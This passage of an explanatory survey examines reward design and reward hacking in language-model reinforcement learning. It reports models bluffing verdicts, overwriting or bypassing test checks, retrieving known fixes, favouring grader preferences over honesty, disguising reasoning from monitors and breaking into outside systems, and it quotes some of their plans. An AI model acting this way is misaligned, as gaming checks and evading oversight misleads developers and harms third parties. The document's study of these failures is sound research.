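The policy maximises its expected reward by stating a confidence of q = p, which gives p². Since p² grows with p, the policy also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Some other scoring rules would remove this incentive. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0.

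The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, without a KL penalty, on HotpotQA questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked information it needed. They measured calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The last two columns of the table are averages over six other question sets.

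| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain every time. Its calibration error also matched its error rate on the other question sets, where it was wrong 46% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the new reward, because the correctness-trained model had to state its confidence only at test time. But adding the score lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point, and it used the same stored answers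 as before, with no human comparisons.

### Claims that a program cannot confirm

For some questions, a program can confirm only one of the possible answers. For example, a failing test proves that code has a bug, but passing tests don't prove that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a reward that is also given for the answer that can't be confirmed. Their models had to say whether a Python function was correct. A model received a reward of r for answering "buggy" if it also gave an input on which the function failed. It always received b for answering "correct", even when the function had a bug. This breaks the rule that every rewarded answer is correct, but without a reward for "correct", the model would have no reason to give that answer when the function had no bug.

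When a function is buggy, a model that bluffs by answering "correct" always receives a reward of b. A model that looks for a failing input receives r with probability p, so its average reward is pr. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average, so in a group containing both kinds of answer, it favours the honest attempt if pr is greater than b and the bluff if pr is less than b. For one of the models, b = 0.3 and p = 0.735, so r must be above 0.41 for GRPO to favour the honest attempt.

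The table shows how that 3-billion-parameter model ended up after 100 steps at different ratios, with one run for each.

| pr/b | Buggy functions called buggy | Correct functions called correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At 1.25, the model had stopped reporting bugs altogether by step 30 before it began to recover. Bottman and Oblomkov explain this by an effect that the simple comparison leaves out. On sound functions, training teaches the model to answer "correct", and because the same weights produce both verdicts, the habit spreads to buggy functions. The condition for an update to increase honesty is therefore closer to

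pr/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures this spillover. It shrinks once the model has settled on "correct" for sound functions. At a ratio of 3 the spillover runs the other way, and the model calls more than half the sound functions buggy. When the researchers trained on buggy functions alone at 1.25, the early drop disappeared, but after 30 steps the model called no sound function correct.

The title refers to what happens just below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov used a logic task in which the model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, again with an unchecked answer that always earned b. At a ratio of 0.95, four runs became less honest at first and then recovered. After 160 steps, they gave the honest verdict on 68–85% of the problems where a bluff was possible. In four matching runs, a lottery replaced the check and rewarded honest attempts at random, as often as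 the starting model's attempts had been valid. All four of these runs ended at 1% or less, because the lottery gave the model no incentive to improve its proofs. Under the real check, the model got better at proving its honest verdicts, and p rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, enough to take the ratio above 1.

The researchers could still recover the right verdict from the bluffing models' internal activations with a linear classifier they had fitted before reinforcement learning. The models still distinguished true from false internally, but they had changed what they reported.

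This is reward hacking, since the bluff raises the reward without serving the goal. A KL penalty would slow it but not reverse it. If the policy can't tell which of its attempts will succeed, the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of bluffing rather than attempting by exp((b − pr)/β), which is above 1 whenever bluffing brings more reward on average. Rewarding only verdicts that come with a valid proof worked better where both verdicts could be proved, as in the logic task, and those runs stayed at least 90% honest throughout. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the measured thresholds depend on one or two runs, so the exact numbers may not carry over to larger systems.

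### Fewer ways of being right

A reward for correctness also does not measure whether a policy can solve a problem in several ways or only one. Researchers often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but expected pass@128 falls from 96% to 50% because the trained model never solves the second problem.

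In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The models trained with RLVR did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In one of the paper's training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

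A model given many attempts at a maths problem can also reach the correct number by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the working on 25 very hard GSM8K problems that the base model had solved at least once, and found a valid derivation for 24 of them. Lower randomness in the trained model's output didn't fully explain the result either. When they raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy, it still fell behind the base model at large k.

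Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't give it new ones. The title of a later paper, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), is a direct reply, claiming that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base when developers control the order or difficulty of the problems. Yue and colleagues had limited their claim to existing methods and left open whether longer or larger training runs would overtake the base model. They tested open models from early 2025 with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results don't establish a limit for later systems. They also used pass@k to measure what a model can do at all, but the trained model is better for a user who takes the first answer.

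GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even the optimum of the penalised objective has little variety. It keeps the starting probability ratio between equally rewarded answers, so rare correct solutions stay rare relative to common ones. When rewards differ, the ratio is multiplied by exp(difference in reward/β), which is more than 10⁴³ for a difference of 0.1 at β = 0.001. A small bonus for format or length would then almost completely determine which correct answer the policy gives.

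This explains why training fails to promote rare solutions, but not why pass@k falls. With a pass/fail reward, the exact optimum makes every correct answer to a prompt more probable than before training. This raises the pass rate on each prompt, and therefore pass@k for every k, so pass@k can fall only if the policy misses the optimum.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes one way this can happen. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution and so have to learn a different one. In the paper's toy example, three of the five possible answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and spreads its correct answers almost as the ideal would. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The example's numbers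 imply that the varied policy scores higher on the penalised objective if β is above about 0.06, and the repetitive one scores higher if β is lower. Lowering β to improve accuracy can therefore push a limited network towards a few safe answers.

The usual KL penalty also does not punish a policy for abandoning valid answers that the reference policy would give, as *ARMOR* (2026) points out. If a policy drops a method that the reference policy uses 1% of the time, and keeps everything else in proportion, the penalty is only 0.01 nats. It would be infinite if the two policies were swapped in the KL divergence.

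Evidence on whether the penalty preserves variety is mixed. When Yue and colleagues added one with a coefficient of 0.001, accuracy on a single attempt hardly changed, but pass@128 was much lower than without it. *SAGE* (2026) reports, citing other work, that weakening or removing the penalty can raise pass@k, but often makes training unstable, leads to reward hacking or lowers accuracy on a single attempt. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the optimum never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference policy might produce. That is true of the optimum, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an answer that unlikely will practically never be sampled.

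GX-Chen and colleagues suggest raising the reward of rare correct answers. Their method picks the correct answer z that the reference policy finds most likely, and gives every other correct answer y a bonus of

β ln( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ).

The bonus cancels the difference in starting probability, so all the correct answers are equally likely at the optimum. Reported results include better quality and more variety in language models and in models that design molecules. However, the method depends heavily on the checker, because if the checker accepts a rare wrong answer, the bonus would make that answer as common as a correct one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a related change, which divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. The paper attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL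 penalty only counteracts it and needs careful tuning.

A user who needs only one correct answer is not harmed when the others disappear. If the designers want many different solutions, the reward is exact, but for a narrower task than the one they intend. The fall in pass@k is a different kind of failure. The reward does not favour solving fewer problems in many attempts, so the training process is at fault.

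### Mixed languages and lost skills

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards for the final answer and the format, and the model's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages even when its answers were correct. The training algorithm included a KL penalty, but this did not prevent the switching. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. According to its report, the added reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find consistent text easier to read.

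The original reward again measured a narrower task exactly, but it left out readable reasoning. The small loss of performance suggests that readability and accuracy competed to some extent, as the attributes a reward includes and those it omits do in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. A program could compute the missing reward too, but DeepSeek needed human judgement to decide that readability justified some loss of accuracy.

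Training on one task can also damage a model's performance on others, but here the evidence is more favourable to reinforcement learning. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates given answers, with GRPO using a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. The paper used these methods to teach a 3-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. At the same level of skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their earlier ability.

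The R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports between forgetting and KL divergence comes from a small image classifier that the researchers built as a test case; for the language models, R² was 0.71. They measured the divergence only on the new task. In the image task, they could also work out which correct labels required the least divergence from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned rather than on the training method itself.

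Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own outputs, which changes the model less than imitating answers from elsewhere. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass/fail reward ends at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. The proof treats training as a series of projections between sets of policies, and small gradient steps can behave differently. In the previous section's example, the closest fully accepted policy would have kept the starting mix of correct answers and accepted errors, but training changed that mix.

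Forgetting is a problem of generalisation, because the reward measures performance only on the new task. These results are a reason to expect a KL penalty to reduce forgetting, but none of the runs used one. Shenfeld and colleagues don't know why moving further on one task disrupts others, or whether the relationship holds for frontier models.

### Situations that training did not cover

In Go, the reward for winning is exactly what the designers want. The program KataGo learned from the results of games it played against itself, and it plays at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, and these won more than 97% of their games against it when it ran at superhuman settings. They win by luring KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The same attack worked on other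 superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that KataGo's central vulnerability persisted in versions trained on the attack to defend against it.

KataGo wasn't hacking its reward, since the blunders lost it the game. Nor was the reward incomplete. The trouble is that a reward teaches a policy only about the situations it meets in training. Let d(s) be how often the current policy visits state s, and Q(s,a) the average reward that follows from taking action a there. The gradient of the average reward is

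∇J = Σ d(s) Σ Q(s,a) ∇π(a|s),

with the first sum over states and the second over actions. A state that the policy never visits has d(s) = 0 and contributes nothing, however accurate the reward would have been there. If the policy were a table with a separate entry for each state, its behaviour in that state would never change. A network uses the same weights everywhere, so training does change its behaviour there, but only as a side effect of what it learned elsewhere. When a strong program plays against itself, it rarely meets the odd positions that an adversary would seek out.

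*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simpler example from the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies on the way to a coin, which earns 10 points. Nothing else earns any. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it for testing, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it often missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

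A second reward that gives 10 points for reaching the right-hand end would assign the same scores as the original reward on every training level. An algorithm trained only on those levels and scores therefore can't distinguish between the two rewards. Which behaviour the agent learns depends on which is easier for the network to learn, and running to the right is apparently easier than recognising a coin.

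More varied levels help the agent distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end of the level. The more often the researchers placed the coin at random during training, the less often the agent ignored it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022) found that spreading the training coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins placed anywhere. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with a different learning algorithm trained first on the original levels, where the coin was always at the end, and then on the test levels, without any reward information from them. It reportedly learned to go for the coin. In each case the improvement came from new situations, while the reward stayed the same.

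Human comparisons alone would not have solved the problem. Someone watching clips from the original levels would prefer those in which the agent gets the coin, but in those clips it also reaches the end. Comparisons would help only if they covered levels where the agent can do one without the other, and on those levels the game's own score would work just as well.

A KL penalty is no more informative than the reward, because developers compute both on the same training prompts or levels. Shenfeld and colleagues' results suggest that when a policy diverges little from the reference policy on those inputs, it also changes little on others. That may preserve skills the reference policy already had, but it can't teach KataGo to handle a position that neither it nor the policy it started from learned to play.

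## Evidence from laboratories' own training runs and from frontier models

The experiments with checkers mostly used small open models. The largest AI companies run the same kind of training on a far greater scale, but they have mostly not published the rewards they use or whether, and how strongly, they penalise KL divergence. Outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to report and on tests of finished models. This evidence shows that reward hacking persists in very capable systems, but the small experiments are much better evidence of its causes.

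### Hacks that appeared during coding training

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published extracts from the written reasoning of models learning to program through reinforcement learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces several of them. In one, the model plans to leave a function called analyze worthless and adds: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In another, the model works out that the tests only call the program's main function and check what it returns, so it decides to return success immediately when the input is empty. The small models in Countdown-Code cheated in similar ways.

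Since the model writes its plan down, an obvious remedy is to have a second model read the reasoning and reduce the reward whenever it finds a plan to cheat. But Rogero reports, citing Baker and colleagues, that putting such a monitor into the training signal can teach a policy to disguise its reasoning while it goes on hacking. The combined reward still favours any hack that the monitor misses. Khalifa and colleagues had more success with a deduction for cheating, but their detector compared files before and after, which no choice of words could affect. A monitor of reasoning judges text that the policy itself writes. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests using monitors to find exploits and then repairing the scoring code, without punishing the policy. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.)

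Learning to hack can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, studied a model that learned to hack in coding environments. According to Rogero, the model became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. A check on code doesn't reward sabotaging safety research, so these behaviours must have spread from what the model learned about hacking.

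Anthropic then tried RLHF, which removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. So human preferences did supply something that the coding reward lacked. The correction may have been partial because the comparisons came mostly from ordinary conversations. As in CoinRun, feedback on one kind of situation may leave behaviour in another unchanged.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model that it may hack, and this worked better. The model is then following its instructions when it exploits the tests, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience along with the hack. Developers can also leave the loopholes open and see where their rewards are weak.

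Rogero notes that researchers don't understand well why inoculation prompting works, and that MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend it only as one of several defences. He also cites *Conditional Misalignment* (2026), which found that common remedies can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it. Inoculation prompting may limit the damage that a hack does to the model's general behaviour, but it doesn't make the reward more accurate, so a developer who wants the policy to learn the task still has to close the loophole.

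### Looking up the repair

Qwen (2026), Alibaba's AI team, describes an exploit that a better test suite would not have caught. The team was training Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. For part of this work, they took real bugs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and rebuilt each project as it stood before the fix. The policy had to fix the bug over many steps, using tools. Its reward depended on completing the task, with deductions for running out of turns and for malformed tool calls.

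A project's version history can contain changes made after the bug was reported, including the fix. The team removed the usual routes to those changes, but later in training the policy learned to retrieve the fix by reconnecting the project to GitHub or downloading another copy. Cutting off the network would have prevented legitimate work, such as installing packages and reading documentation, so the team instead blocked any command that combined a link to the repository with a network tool, and returned a message explaining what was forbidden. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that they had effectively eliminated the hacking.

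A repair copied from GitHub fixes the bug, so it correctly passes the tests. The reward measured the final state of the code exactly, but the developers wanted the policy to learn to work out repairs itself, as it must when nobody has yet fixed the bug. They restricted what the policy could do and left the reward unchanged. They had to do this late in training, because the new exploits appeared only as the policy became more capable and an early inspection would have missed them.

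The team tracked the policy's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of GitHub bugs, with and without the blocker. Without it, the score could include repairs the policy had looked up, so a higher score did not necessarily mean the policy had become better at programming. With the blocker, the policy's average number of turns rose from 50 to 130 during training, which the team interpreted as a growing ability to handle long tasks.

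The same shortcut turns up in finished models. Rogero cites a June 2026 study in which Cursor, a code editor company, used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks. The auditing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

Qwen's account also describes how the team built its verifiers, which companies rarely disclose. For shorter coding problems, the team generated candidate tests with its own models and kept those that agreed best with a majority of independently generated solutions. This avoids human labelling and provides tests for many tasks. But if most of the solutions share a mistake, the tests may enforce it, and the policy will then be rewarded for reproducing it.

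Besides rewarding code that passed unit tests, the team used preference comparisons to cover qualities they had no program to check. Before reinforcement learning, a judging model compared pairs of candidate answers on accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and the team fine-tuned the policy on the ranked results. They report that this made the policy's style more consistent and its explanations clearer.

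### Following the grader or the developer

An agent in CoinRun could earn full reward in training by going for the coin or by running to the right. Similarly, a language model could earn reward by doing what the designers want or by doing what the grader will approve. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking and defines it as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader scores every training output as the designers would, both tendencies produce the same behaviour and earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to distinguish them.

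To separate the influence of the grader's preferences from that of the developer's, researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research changed what a model believed about each. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, then compared how often the two copies used double quotes. They set the two preferences against each other because, if they had changed only the grader's, a model might reasonably have guessed that users wanted the same thing.

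If R₁ is the rate of some behaviour when the grader prefers it, and R₂ is the rate when the grader opposes it, the measure is the difference in log odds:

ln( R₁/(1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂/(1 − R₂) ).

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified all three targets. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's existing bias towards the grader.

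They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader increased from the early to the late checkpoints. Its handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less certain on the other two.

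Another test was about honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
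| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% rate of breaking promises was close to its rate before this fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it this behaviour. The large change came from documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint became more honest after training on either set, perhaps because both drew attention to honesty. A second test, in which the model could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

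All the checkpoints come from one run, which makes this a better comparison than one between different companies' models. Højmark and colleagues also checked other explanations, such as later checkpoints learning the documents better, and found none that adequately accounted for the increase. But no parallel run used a different reward, so the experiment can't show which part of the training was responsible. It also can't show that preference learning would have avoided the problem, since a policy can also learn to pursue high scores from a learned reward model. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently.

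Measured this way, two open models also became more sensitive to the grader's preference after Redwood Research, another safety group, trained them to hack their rewards. For one choice of coding style, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

### What METR found in finished models

A finished model receives no reward for its evaluation score. As METR points out, hacking in an evaluation is only indirect evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the habit over to similar tasks. It doesn't show which reward was responsible, or whether that reward was a program or a learned model.

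METR's 2025 tests of o3 included tasks in software development and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. Its program disabled the synchronisation the scorer needed for timing, then found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated, so it seemed to run almost infinitely fast. Exploits like this give a reward for measured speed an extreme tail. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

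METR detected hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, one of its sets of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 hacked one of those tasks in every run. METR suggests that the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because o3 could read the entire scoring function, although the tasks may also have been harder. These figures are for an earlier version of o3, but the version OpenAI released gave similar results.

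For one task, METR added different instructions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each. The table shows how often the model's first response contained a plan to hack.

| Added instruction | Plans to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The results will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

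A difference of 10 percentage points is only two runs out of 20, so these figures don't show that any of the instructions made hacking more or less common. But o3 often planned to hack despite a direct request not to. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10.

The CoastRunners agent had no information that its designers wanted it to race. o3's reward hacking can't simply have come from a lack of information about what people want, since the model could often state this correctly. More human comparisons might still help by rewarding the model for acting on that information, but they wouldn't add anything new about the goal.

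Reward hacking persists in more recent models. According to Rogero, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The model tried various elaborate ways to obtain the grading rubric from the testing software.

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated on its standard agent software. METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, meaning the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives estimates from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts to cheat. METR considered none of these figures reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal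 teams had to review and approve METR's post before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation.

The rate of cheating that testers detect also depends on how openly a model cheats. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR was somewhat reassured that the behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had caught and disclosed it. But Apollo Research found that Sol mentioned that it was being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 had. It isn't clear whether Sol recognised tests less often or only wrote about them less.

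In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents had spent days trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats. These attempts fit the pattern in o3's training run, but they don't show which training reward produced the behaviour.

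### Whether more capable models hack more

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on practical tasks, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs, that could be solved honestly or through shortcuts. In one run of a task that required searching a large log file for certain records, o3 found a file of precomputed answers intended for the grader and copied them. The answers were correct, so the run passed, but Thaman also counted it as an exploit.

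Each task had a standard version and a harder one with more data, tighter limits and extra checks. The same shortcuts were available in both. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard versions and 23 on the harder ones. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Task success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
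| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models exploited the harder versions more. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often but had very different exploit rates, so ability alone doesn't explain the differences.

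The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and pretraining. V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, while R1-Zero's was reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. This is one of the few cases where the developer has published the kind of reward it used. Thaman calls the comparison strong evidence that training dominated by reinforcement learning is associated with hacking, but acknowledges that it doesn't isolate reinforcement learning from the models' other differences.

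The smallest rates deserve little weight. Thaman tested each model on 10 instances of each task family, with six steps per instance, so each model has 60 scored steps per family. Yet the paper reports a rate of 0.4% for DeepSeek-V3 on one family, and a nonzero rate that low would require more than 200 observations. The large differences between models are more credible than the ranking of models with rates near zero.

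Exploits also became more common in longer sequences of tasks, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. The grader first used hidden data at that step, so the model could no longer fully check its own work. Thaman suggests that this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive.

Thaman made exploits much rarer by changing the environments to protect the files used for grading, restrict access to other files, tighten the checks and vary intermediate results. Averaged over the models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%. The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the observed exploits could therefore be prevented without using human preferences or making the tasks impractical. However, Thaman expects diminishing returns as more capable models find subtler exploits. The results are also limited to 13 models, none of which dates from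 after 2025.

Other studies disagree about capability. Rogero summarises them as follows.

| Study | Do more capable models hack more? |
|---|---|
| Cursor's audit | Generally yes, except among GPT models |
| ImpossibleBench | Generally yes, except among Claude models |
| SpecBench | No, they hack less overall |

The studies measured different things. ImpossibleBench sets problems that a model can pass only by cheating. On an ordinary task, a more capable model may solve the problem honestly where a weaker one would need a shortcut, but it may also find shortcuts that the weaker one would miss. Which effect is larger depends on the difficulty of the task, the strength of the checks and how each company trained its models. Helff and colleagues' trains show the first effect, since GPT-5 took far fewer shortcuts than the much weaker GPT-5 nano. In Qwen's training run, by contrast, new exploits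 appeared as the policy became more capable.

### A learned reward for being nerdy

Learned rewards can also produce behaviour that nobody wanted, so failures of programmed rewards don't by themselves favour learned ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why several of the company's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1.

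The habit was strongest when users had chosen the "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That setting accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. To encourage the personality, OpenAI had trained its models with a special reward, which Rogero describes as a reward model. OpenAI's researchers compared outputs for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets they examined, this reward tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

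OpenAI wanted playful language, but its reward scored one form of it too highly. The habit spread beyond the setting where the reward applied. During training, mentions of these creatures increased by almost the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for later fine-tuning, and found many creature words in the examples used for GPT-5.5. As in Countdown-Code, a quirk rewarded in an early stage of training could carry over to the next.

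A KL penalty would do little to prevent a habit like this. If a model mentioned goblins in one answer in 1,000 and training raised that to one in ten, the KL divergence could increase by less than 0.4 nats. OpenAI removed the reward, filtered creature words from the training data and retired the Nerdy personality. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction about the creatures to its coding tool.

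The goblin references were much less serious than tampering with tests, but OpenAI could explain them more convincingly than METR could explain o3's cheating, because OpenAI's researchers had access to the reward and could score comparable outputs with and without the suspect words. Outside evaluators see only the finished model's behaviour and can't run the same comparison when the developer keeps the reward private.
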